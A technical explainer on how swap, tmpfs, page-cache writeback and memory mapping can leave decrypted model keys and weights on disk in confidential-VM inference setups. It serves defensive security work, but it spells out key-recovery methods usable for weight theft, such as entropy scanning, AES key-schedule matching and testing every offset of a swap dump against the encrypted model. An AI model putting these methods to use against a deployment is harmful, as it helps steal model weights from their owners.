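# How swap, hibernation and the page cache write decrypted keys and model weights to disk

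## How memory is managed and where the trusted boundary lies

Operating systems routinely copy data from memory to storage when programs need more memory than the machine has, when the machine hibernates, and when a program's changes to a file have to be written to disk. This is harmless for most data, but it becomes a security problem when a file is kept encrypted on disk and decrypted only in memory. Each of these routes can write the decrypted contents back to disk, where they may stay long after the program has ended.

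Large AI models are often files of this kind. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer. Developers still have a commercial reason to send weights to machines they do not control. In a reference architecture for such deployments, NVIDIA notes that enterprise customers want to process their data in their own cloud accounts or data centres. NVIDIA proposes delivering the model fully encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that has proved what it is running.

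### Pages, clean and dirty

The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* describes how Linux manages memory, and other major operating systems work in broadly the same way. Physical memory is divided into fixed-size pages, usually of 4 KiB each (x86 processors also support "huge" pages of 2 MiB or 1 GiB). Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables maintained by the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can therefore take a page away from a program, use the memory for something else, and bring the contents back after a short delay when the program next accesses them. A program that keeps a decryption key in a variable normally has no indication of whether that variable has been in memory or on disk.

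Where an evicted page goes depends on whether there is a file behind it. A file-backed page holds part of a file. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps the contents in the page cache so that it doesn't have to read them from disk again. When a program writes to a file, the new data also goes into the page cache first, and the kernel writes it to the storage device later, in a step called writeback. Until then the page is dirty, meaning that it has changes not yet written to storage. An anonymous page has no file behind it. Programs keep their working data in stacks and heaps, which consist of anonymous pages. The only place on disk for these pages is swap, which the kernel sets aside for evicted memory.

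| Page | Example | What the kernel does when it needs the memory |
|---|---|---|
| File-backed, clean | Encrypted weights just read from disk | Drops the page, since the file still has the data |
| File-backed, dirty | Decrypted weights that a program has just saved to a file | Writes the page to the file, then frees it |
| Anonymous, dirty | A key in a program's heap | Writes the page to swap, if the machine has any |
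| Anonymous, clean | The same heap page, back from swap and unchanged since | Drops the page, since swap already has a copy |

The last row comes from Igalia's *Introduction to Linux Memory Management*. A page can be back in memory and in active use while an identical copy remains in swap.

When memory runs short, the kernel can send files in a memory-backed file system, such as Linux's tmpfs, to swap. These files have names and paths like any others but aren't backed by a disk, so the kernel treats their pages much like anonymous ones. Administrators often put secrets in such file systems to keep them off the disk, but swapping can still write them there.

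When free memory falls below a threshold called the low watermark, a background process called kswapd starts to scan for pages that it can free or write out. Below a further threshold, the min watermark, a program that requests memory has to wait while the kernel reclaims some. If that also fails, the kernel kills a process. The kernel does not consider whether a page holds a key at any of these stages. Some pages are exempt from eviction, chiefly those holding the kernel's own data and the buffers that devices read and write directly, but a model server's heap is not.

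### The confidential VM and its trusted boundary

Encrypting a model on disk does not protect it from whoever runs the machine, because the administrator of a physical server can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine (VM) on it. A confidential VM is one whose memory the processor protects from the host, meaning the physical machine, its hypervisor (the software that runs the VMs) and its operator. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. In SEV-SNP, as *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains, each VM gets a random encryption key at boot, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts everything that passes from the processor to the memory chips. The hypervisor still controls when the VM runs and how much memory it gets, but it cannot read what the memory contains. The trusted boundary separates the components that are allowed access to plaintext from everything else.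 NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component with access to plaintext weights, prompts or intermediate results to be inside it. The guest (the VM's own operating system and programs), the processor and a GPU in confidential mode are therefore inside the boundary, while the host's software, the host's staff and the storage are outside.

### One model, from ciphertext to GPU

The model's developer first encrypts the weights. Tensorizer, a library for saving and loading models, does this with a variant of XSalsa20-Poly1305, according to CoreWeave. The cipher is symmetric, so the same 32-byte key encrypts and decrypts the weights. The developer then puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage and the key in a key management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) allows this storage to be less secure than the confidential VM, on the assumption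 that nobody can decrypt the file without the key.

To get the model key, the confidential VM has to pass attestation, a check of signed evidence about its hardware and software. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier first sends the VM a nonce, a random number used once. A client program in the VM collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, together with measurements (cryptographic hashes) of the VM's own software, and binds all of it to the nonce so that nobody can replay old evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values. If they match, the key service sends the model key into the VM over a secure channel. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the VM includes a temporary public key in its signed evidence, and the service encrypts the model key to that public key so that only this VM can decrypt it.

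The model key is now in the guest's ordinary memory, usually in several places. The program that received it holds a copy in its heap. The model server also needs a copy, which it can get in several ways. In the confidential containers that Red Hat described in June 2026, a workload can request a key from a web address that exists only inside the VM, or receive it as an environment variable or as a file in a mounted volume. The inference server vLLM has an option that takes the path of a file containing the key. An environment variable is in the process's anonymous memory, and child processes normally inherit a copy. A key file is in the page cache and, unless its file system is memory-backed, also on a disk. The server holds another copy in its heap during decryption. Unless someone has taken special measures, the guest's kernel can write any of these pages to storage.

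The plaintext weights appear next, when the server loads the model. It reads the encrypted file into clean file-backed pages, which are harmless because they hold only ciphertext, and then decrypts the data into its heap. Tensorizer decrypts chunks of up to 2 MiB in place, so each ciphertext buffer becomes a plaintext buffer without a second allocation. The heap then contains many anonymous pages of readable weights. A cruder method is to decrypt the whole model to a new file, which a server without encryption support can load. This creates dirty file-backed pages, which the kernel writes to the file's disk even when memory is plentiful. Newer formats remove one reason for using this method. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, 2025) extends the common Safetensors format so that existing software, including vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, decrypts the weights transparently as it loads them.

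Finally, the server copies the weights to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how, in confidential mode, the driver in the VM and the firmware in the GPU agree on a session key. The driver encrypts the weights again and passes them through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can see, and the GPU decrypts them into its own protected memory. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the link itself and do without the buffer. With either method, the weights are in the VM's memory as plaintext before the transfer. NVIDIA's unified virtual memory automatically moves pages between GPU memory and main memory, depending on whether the GPU or the main processor needs the data, so a program that uses it may have weights back in main memory well after loading has finished.

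Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that would avoid most of this. Only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the main processor forwards ciphertext it cannot read. Main memory then never contains the key or the decrypted weights, so neither can reach a disk from there. NVIDIA's published flow instead releases the key into the VM.

### The disk is outside the boundary

In a confidential VM, all the plaintext on the main processor's side of this path sits in private memory, which the host cannot read. That protection does not extend to data that leaves the memory. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, describes confidential computing as covering data in use, as opposed to data at rest or in transit. It lists among the threats a misbehaving host's full control of data passing between the guest and the devices that the host manages. A virtual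 disk is normally such a device. The processor decrypts memory for the guest automatically, so when the guest's kernel evicts a page, it passes plaintext to the disk driver. Unless software inside the guest encrypts the page first, readable weights or a readable key end up on the host's disk, even if the memory encryption works as designed and nobody attacks the processor.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "an attacker pulling unencrypted weights off disk" among the threats that its architecture defends against. This defence works only if the guest writes no unencrypted weights, which depends on how the developer has built and configured the guest. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows a guest to write weights only to encrypted storage inside the VM, and only where policy permits. Temporary readable files must stay in the guest's own temporary storage until the guest deletes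 them at shutdown. Whoever builds the image has to follow these rules, and a swap file left enabled would break them without any error message.

The obvious remedy is to encrypt inside the guest, though this has proved difficult to do properly. Red Hat requires it for persistent volumes because the host formats and mounts standard volumes and can therefore read them. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reported that eight confidential computing systems relied on a Linux disk-encryption format designed with stolen laptops in mind, in which the disk itself stores the description of how to decrypt it. A host with write access to the disk could change that description to specify a cipher that leaves data unencrypted. The guest would then open the disk without detecting the change and write its secrets in plaintext. Trail of Bits had no sign that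 anyone had exploited the flaw, and most of the projects had patched it by the time of publication. Still, all eight systems had been vulnerable even though their designers had encrypted the disk.

### Four readers of a disk

Whether a leftover page does any damage depends on who gets to read the disk, and four readers cover most cases.

- An intruder who later gains root, meaning full administrative rights, on the running machine. The system has already unlocked its encrypted disks, so the intruder reads them as the system does. Such a person can also read current memory. What the disk adds is the past: a key that a careful program wiped from memory last week may still be in swap. Confidential VMs are not immune, since NVIDIA explicitly leaves vulnerable inference code inside the VM out of what its architecture protects against.
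- The host operator. For a VM, the operator usually owns the storage and can copy a virtual disk at any moment without the guest's knowledge, or keep old snapshots of it. The operator can also alter the disk, as the LUKS2 case shows. NVIDIA trusts this party to keep the service available, but not with keys, unencrypted weights or decrypted memory.
- A thief of the drive, who has the hardware but not the running system. Disk encryption works well against theft, provided that the key is not on the same drive.
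- The drive's next owner, who acquires it by resale, by return to a vendor or through careless disposal. This person needs no break-in and has unlimited time.

A measure that stops one of these readers may not stop another. For example, full-disk encryption by the host stops the thief but not the host operator.

### A leaked key and a leaked page of weights

The decryption key is far smaller than the model weights, and leaks of the two have different consequences. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a 4 KiB page holds 2,048 weights, and a model with 500 billion parameters takes up a terabyte, or about 244 million pages. Somebody who recovers one page of weights from a disk learns nothing about the rest. To steal the model this way, they would have to recover most of the pages and put them in order. That is far from impossible, since a machine short of memory may swap out many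 gigabytes, but the damage grows with the amount of weights that leaks.

A single 4,096-byte page can expose the whole 32-byte model key. Someone who reads the page doesn't need to know where the key is, because a 32-byte sequence can start at only 4,065 positions, and a computer can quickly test each candidate on a piece of the encrypted model file. The correct key decrypts the whole file. They also need a copy of that file, but the design assumes that outsiders may get one, and the host operator often stores it already. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which someone steals the ciphertext and waits for a means of decrypting it. An old swap partition containing the key would provide that means. Changing the key afterwards protects new copies of the model, but the old key still decrypts the stolen one.

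Developers have some control over how much a single key can decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, since a compromise of the key may expose everything it encrypted. Zhu's format encrypts each tensor (a block of the numbers that make up a model) separately, which would limit the loss from a compromised key if the tensors had different keys. But a server that runs the complete model needs all the keys and may well hold them in memory at the same time, quite possibly on the same page.

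## Which pages swap writes out and what it leaves behind

A key or a stretch of decrypted weights in a server's heap goes to swap only if the kernel picks its page for eviction. That choice depends on how recently a program used the page and on other demand for memory.

### From a memory shortage to a swap slot

Linux fills spare memory with cached file contents, so a busy machine has little free memory most of the time, and reclaim (the kernel's search for pages it can free) is routine. Loading a model can trigger it, because reading a 130 GiB encrypted file puts up to 130 GiB of ciphertext into the page cache. According to lecture slides from Charles University, once kswapd has woken at the low watermark, it works until free memory reaches the high watermark, while a program that has to reclaim memory itself stops at the min watermark. The Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for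 /proc/sys/vm/* gives the default gap between watermarks as 0.1% of memory, or about 131 MiB on a machine with 128 GiB, so the kernel tends to reclaim often and a little at a time.

The kernel ranks pages roughly by how recently programs have used them, with separate lists for anonymous and file-backed pages. When a program touches a page, the processor sets a bit in the page table. The kernel periodically checks and clears these bits, and pages whose bits stay clear move towards the end of the list, where eviction starts. A model server uses the model key for the minutes it takes to load the weights, and then perhaps not again for weeks. Unless the key shares its page with busier data, that page soon becomes one of the least recently used in the process, and so one of the likeliest to be swapped out.

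The kernel next reserves a slot, a page-sized space in the swap area, for the anonymous page. *Swap Table* (Li and Song) explains that the kernel identifies a slot by its swap device and the offset at which the page's data begins. The kernel puts this swap entry into the program's page table in place of the physical address and passes the page to the disk driver. Once the write is complete, the kernel can use the memory for something else. If the program accesses the page during the write, the kernel keeps the page in memory, but the disk may already have a copy.

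When the program next uses the address, the processor finds no valid translation and raises a page fault, and the kernel reads the data back from the slot. To improve performance, the kernel fetches eight neighbouring slots at once by default, because it swapped out pages that are next to each other in swap together. The layout of a swap area therefore preserves some of the order in which pages left memory, which would help anyone trying to piece together a large object from a copy of the disk.

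### What swappiness changes, and why tmpfs counts

When memory is short, the kernel can evict anonymous pages, file-backed pages or some of each. An administrator can influence the balance with a setting called swappiness, which runs from 0 to 200 and gives a rough measure of how long swap reads and writes take compared with file reads and writes. At 100, the kernel treats the two as equally fast and puts equal pressure on both kinds of page. The default of 60 leaves 140 for files, so the kernel acts as if swap reads and writes took about 2.3 times as long. Values above 100 suit swap that is faster than the file system, such as compressed swap kept in memory.

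At the default setting, the kernel prefers to drop file-backed pages but may still swap out idle anonymous ones while there is cached ciphertext it could drop instead, so a key can reach the disk before the machine runs out of memory. Lowering swappiness makes this less likely, but setting it to 0 doesn't turn swap off. According to the kernel documentation, swapping still begins once free and file-backed pages together fall below a zone's high watermark (a zone is one of the regions into which the kernel divides memory). By that point there is almost no cache left to drop, and a server that has just decrypted a large model into its heap can easily reach it. Swappiness affects which pages the kernel removes when it has a choice, but if the programs' anonymous memory is bigger than the machine's memory, the excess goes to swap at any setting.

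The kernel counts files in tmpfs as anonymous memory in this balance, because it has no disk file to reload them from. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Tmpfs*, the file system allows swapping by default, but an administrator can forbid it with a mount option.

The mechanism behind tmpfs also handles memory that programs share, including the directory /dev/shm, which an inference server's worker processes often use to exchange data. By default a tmpfs can grow to half of the machine's physical memory, so one on a server with 128 GiB of memory could hold almost half of a 130 GiB model. After someone unmounts a tmpfs, no program can open its files and the documentation describes them as lost, but any blocks that had already gone to swap are still on the disk.

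### What a freed slot still holds

The kernel frees a swap slot when nothing refers to it any more, for example because the program has exited. It marks the slot as available but by default doesn't overwrite it, so the old page stays there until the kernel writes another page to the same slot. By contrast, Linux clears a page of memory before giving it to another program.

Provos (2000), in *Encrypting Virtual Memory*, examined several swap partitions on machines at the University of Michigan's Center for Information Technology Integration and found login passwords, e-mail messages, shell command histories and web addresses. He also found pass phrases for the encryption program PGP, including his own, and keys from ssh-agent, which holds keys for remote logins in memory. He was surprised to find old passwords that he had not used for months alongside his current one. The paper gives no totals,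 so we can't tell how common such finds were, but people at the center routinely used encryption and some of their pass phrases were still written to disk.

Provos also measured how long the system needs the copy of a page in swap. In one desktop session, plotted on a scale of 70 minutes, it needed most copies for only a few minutes. The data stays on disk after that until the system reuses the space. The passwords that survived for months were in space that the system had released long before and not yet reused. Provos estimated that a swap partition can retain data for years, depending on how the machine is used, and shutting the machine down does not erase it.

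A secret written to swap may survive longer on a machine that rarely swaps than on one that swaps all the time, where new pages soon overwrite old ones. A server that ran short of memory only once, while loading a model, may keep the pages it swapped out until somebody wipes or replaces the disk. Zero swap usage means only that no slot is in use, so old pages may still be on the disk.

The kernel could overwrite each swap slot when freeing it. Provos considered this but built encryption into OpenBSD's swap instead. Erasing a slot requires an extra write, often just before new data would overwrite it anyway, and the old data survives if someone cuts the power or takes the disk before the kernel erases it.

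### How secrets spread through a program's memory

The kernel is more likely to swap out a copy of a secret if more pages contain one and keep it longer. To count such copies, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, ran complete systems inside a simulated PC that attached a marker to every byte of memory. When a password entered the system, they marked its bytes as sensitive, and the simulator then marked every copy of those bytes and every value computed from them.

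In one experiment, an Apache web server received a password over the network and passed it to a short Perl script that did nothing with it. After the system had finished with the request, the full password was still readable in eight places: a network buffer and a pipe buffer in the kernel, three buffers in Apache, and an input buffer and two strings in Perl. Linux does not swap out kernel buffers, but it can swap out the memory holding the other six copies. Like Apache and Perl, the browser Mozilla and the text editor Emacs freed their buffers without clearing them, so a copy could remain in the heap long after the program needed it.

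A model key that a server fetches from a key service takes a similar path, through the kernel's network code, an encryption library, a web client and a text decoder, before the program has it in a variable. Any of these may leave a copy that remains after the program wipes the variable. The wiping can also fail. Chow and colleagues report that compilers from Borland, Microsoft and GNU removed the instructions that clear a buffer, which seemed redundant because no later instruction read the buffer. Many cryptographic libraries by experienced programmers had this fault. C libraries have since added clearing functions that the compiler has to leave in place, but programmers must know to use them.

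Data can stay in memory for weeks after a program frees it. In a follow-up, *Shredding Your Garbage*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005) filled 64 MB of memory with recognisable 20-byte stamps on machines in daily use, freed the memory and searched for the stamps once a day. Immediately after the memory was freed, 2 to 4 MB of stamps remained. After 14 days the three machines retained between 23 KB and 3 MB. The best of them, a Linux server, still had about 7 KB after 28 days, mostly in small gaps that later data had not filled. The search covered memory and not disks, and some of the stamps were in kernel pages that cannot go to swap, so the figures do not directly measure the risk of swapping. They do show that normal activity cannot be relied on to overwrite a key soon after a program has finished with it. As a remedy, Chow and colleagues tested clearing all memory as soon as a program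 or the kernel frees it, which slowed most workloads by about 1%.

*CVE-2023-32784*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a more recent case in the password manager KeePass, versions 2.x before 2.54. An attacker could recover all but the first character of the master password from the Windows swap file, a hibernation file or a memory dump, even if the user had locked or closed KeePass. SecurityWeek reported that the password text box left a string in memory for each character typed, and that .NET, the platform KeePass runs on, makes such strings nearly impossible to remove. Emacs did almost the same thing in the 2004 experiments, building up a password from one-character strings and leaving them for its garbage collector. Much of today's model-serving software is written in Python, which has the same weakness. Python's strings and byte strings are immutable,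 so a program that receives a key in one of them has no regular way to overwrite it.

### How a key stands out in a large dump

The size of a swap area, which may be tens of gigabytes, does little to hide a 16- or 32-byte key, because keys do not look like the data around them. A good key is random, so it has high entropy, meaning that no byte helps to predict the next. A random 32-byte key contains about 30 different byte values on average. Most memory contains text, addresses, small numbers and long runs of zeros, which are far more repetitive. Shamir and van Someren (1999), in *Playing ‘Hide and Seek’ with Stored Keys*, proposed visual and statistical tests that use this contrast to find regions of a memory image that might contain a key.

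Such tests also raise false alarms, because compressed and encrypted data look random too. Model weights look partly random. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, one byte of each weight looks nearly random, while the other usually takes one of a few values because most weights are close to zero. A search for keys therefore raises more false alarms in a dump full of weights than in a dump from an office computer.

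The widely used cipher AES leaves a much clearer trace. AES first expands the key into a series of round keys, one for the start and one for each stage of the encryption. Software normally computes this series, called the key schedule, once and keeps it in memory for as long as it uses the key. The schedule for a 128-bit key consists of 11 round keys of 16 bytes each, or 176 bytes in all, and the schedule for a 256-bit key takes up 240 bytes. The schedule begins with the key itself, and each four-byte word after that combines two earlier words according to a fixed rule.

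In the 240-byte schedule, the first 32 bytes determine the other 208. A program can go through a dump byte by byte and check whether the data at each position follow this rule. The odds that random data would do so are 1 in 2 to the power of 1,664, so in practice every match is a real key. The search requires no knowledge of the software that used the key. The schedule is also redundant enough that the search can succeed even if some bits are wrong, although a page in swap is normally an exact copy.

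Some model keys don't leave this trace. Tensorizer's encryption is based on XSalsa20, a cipher that has no key schedule of this kind. Finding such a key requires trying candidate keys on the encrypted model, which takes longer but is still feasible, as the following example shows.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on a machine that is slightly too small

Suppose a server has 128 GiB of memory, of which 122 GiB is available to programs, and decrypts a model with 70 billion parameters into its heap. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 billion bytes, or 130.4 GiB. Other anonymous memory, including the server program's own data, brings the total to 138.4 GiB, which is 16.4 GiB more than is available. If the machine has that much swap, the kernel has to move about 4.3 million pages there, which could take about nine seconds on an SSD that writes 2 GB per second. Without enough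 swap, the kernel will end up killing a process, probably the server program.

If all the swapped-out pages hold weights, 12.6% of the model is in swap, or 8.8 billion weights. The share could be smaller, because the kernel may first evict some of the 8 GiB of memory that doesn't hold weights. If it evicted all 8 GiB, it would need to swap out only 8.4 GiB of weights, or 6.4% of the model. But that 8 GiB includes the part of the heap that holds the model key, so evicting all of it would also write the key to disk, unless the server has locked the key's page in memory.

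Someone with a copy of the 16.4 GiB would then have about 17.6 billion possible starting positions for a 32-byte key. A single processor core that tested a million candidate keys per second on the encrypted model file would try them all in about five hours.

At most 12.6% of the model can be swapped out at any one moment, but a swap area much larger than 16.4 GiB can accumulate more of it over time. When the server copies its weights to the GPU, it reads all of them, including those in swap. Each page read back in pushes another out, and the freed slots keep their old contents until the kernel reuses them.

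A host operator who copies the virtual disk at intervals can collect even more. If each of ten restarts left a random 12.6% of the weights in swap, ten copies of the disk, one after each restart, would cover about 74% of the model. Real coverage would probably grow more slowly, since the kernel is likely to evict many of the same pages each time.

The example depends on the server keeping all the decrypted weights in memory at once. A loader that decrypts one tensor, copies it to the GPU and frees the memory before starting the next needs only a few gigabytes and would probably cause no swapping on this machine. The kernel could still swap out the page holding the key if that page sat idle.

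### What part of a model is worth

Nobody can run a language model with an eighth of its weights, because every answer depends on calculations in all of its layers. Research on stealing models still gives partial copies some value, though most of it concerns other routes, such as faults in memory chips, power measurements or queries to a public service. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) treats incomplete theft as the normal case, since methods that extract weights through faults in memory chips leave some bits unrecovered in practice. It defines a model's recovery rate as the share of parameters that an attack exposes. For the server above, that rate is at most 12.6% at any one moment.

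*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered a single layer of some of OpenAI's production language models. The attack used only answers from the company's public interface, and OpenAI had given permission. Once multiplied by a matrix that the attacker doesn't know, the stolen weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007. The attack also revealed the layer's size, a design choice that OpenAI had kept private, and OpenAI confirmed the figure. It did not produce a usable model. Pages from swap would contain the exact values, with no unknown matrix, but whoever found them would have to work out which part of the model each page came from.

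The most direct evidence that a fragment saves an imitator money comes from a much smaller model. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the attackers measured a chip's power consumption to extract the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 21 layers. They could not recover all the weights, even with 200,000 recordings at a cost of more than $5,000. They then trained a complete model starting from the lower layers they had recovered, and needed less training data than they would have from scratch to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The copies were also better for preparing adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that made the original give wrong answers.

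It is unclear how far this result applies to a large language model. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the model in the example has some six thousand times as many. The attackers also had whole layers from the bottom of the network, where the most reusable features are, whereas swap would contain whatever pages the kernel evicted, possibly scattered over every layer. A thief who had to train the missing seven-eighths of a 70-billion-parameter model would still pay most of the original training cost.

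But if the secret model was fine-tuned from a model with public weights, the thief could fill the gaps with those weights and immediately have a working model with some of the owner's changes. None of these three studies tested whether an eighth of the changes would noticeably alter the model's behaviour.

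## When the page cache writes decrypted file data to disk

A machine with plenty of memory may never swap, but its kernel still writes changed pages of a file to the file's location on disk, usually within about half a minute, so that saved files can survive a power cut. A program that decrypts a model into an ordinary file therefore puts plaintext on the disk, unless some layer between the page cache and the disk encrypts it again.

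A decrypted file on disk is also more useful to a thief than loose pages from swap, because it has a name and the file system records the order of its blocks. Whoever copies the disk can therefore load the model.

### What starts writeback

Kernel threads called flushers carry out writeback. The common Linux file system ext4 does not choose disk blocks for new data until writeback, according to a comment under LWN's *Fast commits for ext4* (2021). This practice is called delayed allocation.

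The flushers usually write dirty data to disk because it has reached a set age. The Linux kernel documentation describes one setting for how often the flushers wake up and another for how old dirty data must be before they write it. The defaults in the Linux kernel's *mm/page-writeback.c* are 5 and 30 seconds, so a small file normally goes to disk 30 to 35 seconds after a program first changes it. According to the flusher code in Android's *fs writeback*, the kernel measures this age per file, starting when a program first dirties one of the file's pages. Once the age exceeds 30 seconds, the flusher writes the file's dirty pages, including any that the program changed a moment ago.

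The flushers also start when dirty data exceeds the background threshold, by default 10% of available memory. They then write data of any age until the amount falls below the threshold. They include all the dirty files on the disk they are writing to, so a new key file can be written early because another program is saving a large model.

A higher threshold, 20% by default, limits how far dirty data can accumulate. At 15%, halfway between the two thresholds, the current code starts putting the writing process to sleep for at most 200 milliseconds at a time while the flushers catch up. The documentation instead describes the higher threshold as the point at which the process itself starts to write data out.

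These percentages refer to available memory, which the kernel calculates as free pages plus cached file pages, minus a reserve. Memory in programs' heaps doesn't count, so a server that already has a large model in its heap has lower thresholds than an idle machine of the same size.

A program can also force writeback by calling fsync, which returns only after the device reports that it has stored the file's data. Programs that save files carefully do this routinely, often through a library. The Build's *all your gucs in a row*, a guide for administrators of the PostgreSQL database, describes gigabytes of accumulated data going to disk at once when the database calls fsync. On ext4, a rename can also trigger writeback. Many programs replace a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old one, and ext4 starts writing the new file's data to disk before it carries out the rename.

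### Deleting a decrypted model after a minute

Suppose a machine has 256 GiB of available memory, and a process decrypts the 140 GB model from the earlier example into a file. At 2 GB per second, this takes 70 seconds. The background threshold is 25.6 GiB, or 27.5 GB. The process reaches it after about 14 seconds, and the flushers begin writing plaintext to disk, even though 90% of the available memory is still free or holds clean pages.

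If the disk also accepts 2 GB per second, it keeps up from then on. After a minute the process has written 120 GB, of which about 92 GB has reached the disk. Stopping the process and deleting the file at that point is too late, because two-thirds of the model is already on the disk in readable form. A disk half as fast would have received about 46 GB by then.

A 10 GB file would take five seconds to write and would stay below the threshold. If no other program wrote much and nothing called fsync, it would go to disk when it was 30 to 35 seconds old. Deleting it after 20 seconds would probably keep it off the disk, but deleting it after a minute would again be too late.

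Several ordinary conditions shorten the 14 seconds:

- If 130 GiB of the 256 GiB already holds a model in a program's heap, the background threshold falls to 12.6 GiB, which the process reaches in under seven seconds.
- The kernel can apply a second set of thresholds to a container with its own memory limit. With 16 GiB available to the container, writeback would start after 2.4 GiB at the latest, or 1.3 seconds.
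- An administrator can set the thresholds in bytes, an option that developers added in *mm: add dirty_background_bytes and dirty_bytes sysctls* because percentages had become too coarse for machines with a lot of memory. A background threshold of 256 MiB, which might suit a database, would leave about an eighth of a second.

Lengthening the delay is less reliable. Raising the thresholds doesn't change the 30-second age rule. Setting the wake-up interval to zero turns off periodic writeback, but the thresholds and fsync still trigger writes, and any user can run sync, which writes every dirty file on the machine to disk.

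An administrator who clears the page cache to remove a decrypted file from memory can end up writing the file to disk. Linux's drop_caches control frees only clean pages, so its documentation suggests running sync first, which cleans dirty pages by writing them to disk.

Future kernels may write this data to disk even sooner. LWN's *Initiating writeback earlier* reports that developers at the 2026 Linux storage and memory summit broadly agreed that writeback should start sooner, but not on how to do it. The code in Android's copy of the kernel already starts writeback early for writes that a program marks as not worth caching. A program that writes a large model file once could reasonably mark those writes this way.

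### Encryption below the page cache

Storage encryption protects a decrypted file only if the encryption happens after the data leaves the page cache. The main Linux encryption systems do this at different levels.

| System | Where it encrypts | What the page cache holds | What writeback puts on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| dm-crypt | Below the file system, for a whole disk or partition | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
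| fscrypt | Inside the file system, for chosen directories | Plaintext | Ciphertext for those directories, plaintext for others |
| eCryptfs | In a file system stacked on top of another | Both plaintext and ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| FUSE encryption | In an ordinary program that acts as a file system | Plaintext, and usually ciphertext as well | Ciphertext, unless the program saves readable temporary files |

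When a program reads a file through dm-crypt, the kernel decrypts each block as it loads it into memory. The cached page then holds plaintext, but it is clean, so the kernel can drop it without writing anything. If the program changes the page, dm-crypt encrypts the new contents before they are written to disk. The plaintext stays in memory in both cases, though a hibernation image may include it.

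This protection depends on where the file is stored. If somebody copies a file from an encrypted volume to a directory on an unencrypted disk, the kernel creates new dirty pages for the new file, and the page cache does not record that their contents came from an encrypted source. Decrypting a model into /tmp has the same result if /tmp is on an unencrypted disk.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* explains that fscrypt can encrypt different files with different keys and leave others unencrypted. One directory can therefore be encrypted while another on the same file system is not, so an operator has to check which directory a loader uses for temporary files, as well as whether the disk has encryption enabled. fscrypt also leaves file sizes and timestamps readable. An observer could guess that a 140 GB file holds a model with about 70 billion two-byte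 parameters, a number the developer might want to keep private.

A stacked file system such as eCryptfs gives programs decrypted files and stores the encrypted versions in a second file system underneath. The kernel caches pages for both layers. The upper pages contain plaintext but have no disk blocks. When the kernel writes back an upper page, eCryptfs encrypts it into the lower file, and the kernel then writes the lower file's pages to disk.

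FUSE lets an ordinary program provide a file system. The kernel sends read and write requests to the program, which does the encryption. During writeback, the kernel passes the decrypted pages to the program, which encrypts them before sending them to storage. But the program's buffers are anonymous pages, which the kernel can swap out. Some FUSE programs also keep a local cache of files to speed up slow network storage. If that cache holds decrypted files on an unencrypted disk, the flushers will write plaintext there.

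### Mapped weight files

Model loaders often map a weight file into memory with the mmap system call instead of reading it into a buffer. The file then appears as a range of addresses, and the kernel loads each page when the program first accesses it. If the program only reads the pages, they remain clean and the mapping writes nothing to disk. Plaintext weights must already be in a readable file before a loader can map them, so the exposure depends on where that file is and whether encryption protects it.

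If the program decrypts the weights in place, inside a shared mapping, its changes go directly to the page cache. The flushers then write the dirty pages to the mapped file. If that file is the encrypted model on an ordinary disk, plaintext replaces the ciphertext, perhaps while the model is still loading.

When a program first writes to a page in a private mapping, the kernel makes a copy of the page. The copy is anonymous memory, so writeback never writes it to the encrypted file, and the decrypted data can reach a disk only through swap or hibernation. In source code, a private mapping may differ from a shared one by a single flag, MAP_PRIVATE instead of MAP_SHARED. Opening the model file read-only guards against using MAP_SHARED by mistake, because Linux then refuses a writable shared mapping.

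### Direct I/O and temporary files

Some storage software uses direct I/O, which moves data between a program's buffer and the disk without going through the page cache. Reading an encrypted model this way avoids filling the cache with ciphertext, which may reduce the pressure to swap. Writing plaintext this way does not protect it. As the Ext4 wiki's *Life of an ext4 write request* notes, direct I/O does not use writeback, so the data goes to the disk at once, leaving no time to delete the file first. If dm-crypt is underneath, it still encrypts the data.

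With ordinary writes, deleting a file early can prevent a leak. Kara (2017), a kernel developer at SUSE, told the ext4 mailing list that the kernel discards a deleted file's dirty data, and that none of it has to reach the disk if the file fits in memory and within the dirty limit.

Leventhal (2026), in *[BUG/RFC] write-open file THP cache purge can discard dirty page cache*, reported a bug that made some kernels run the same discarding step on files that still existed. In the test, a program added 16 KiB to a file and later read back only zeros, because the kernel had cancelled the dirty pages without writing them. Leventhal warned that any single attempt was a race against background writeback. Deleting a decrypted file involves the same race, since writeback may put the data on disk before the kernel discards it.

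The file must also be closed. If a program deletes a file but keeps it open, this removes only the name. Oracle's *temporary files in linux* explains that the file is still on disk and takes up space, as does one opened with O_TMPFILE, a flag that creates a file without a name. The flusher code skips files that the kernel is freeing, but it writes nameless files that are still in use to disk on the normal schedule.

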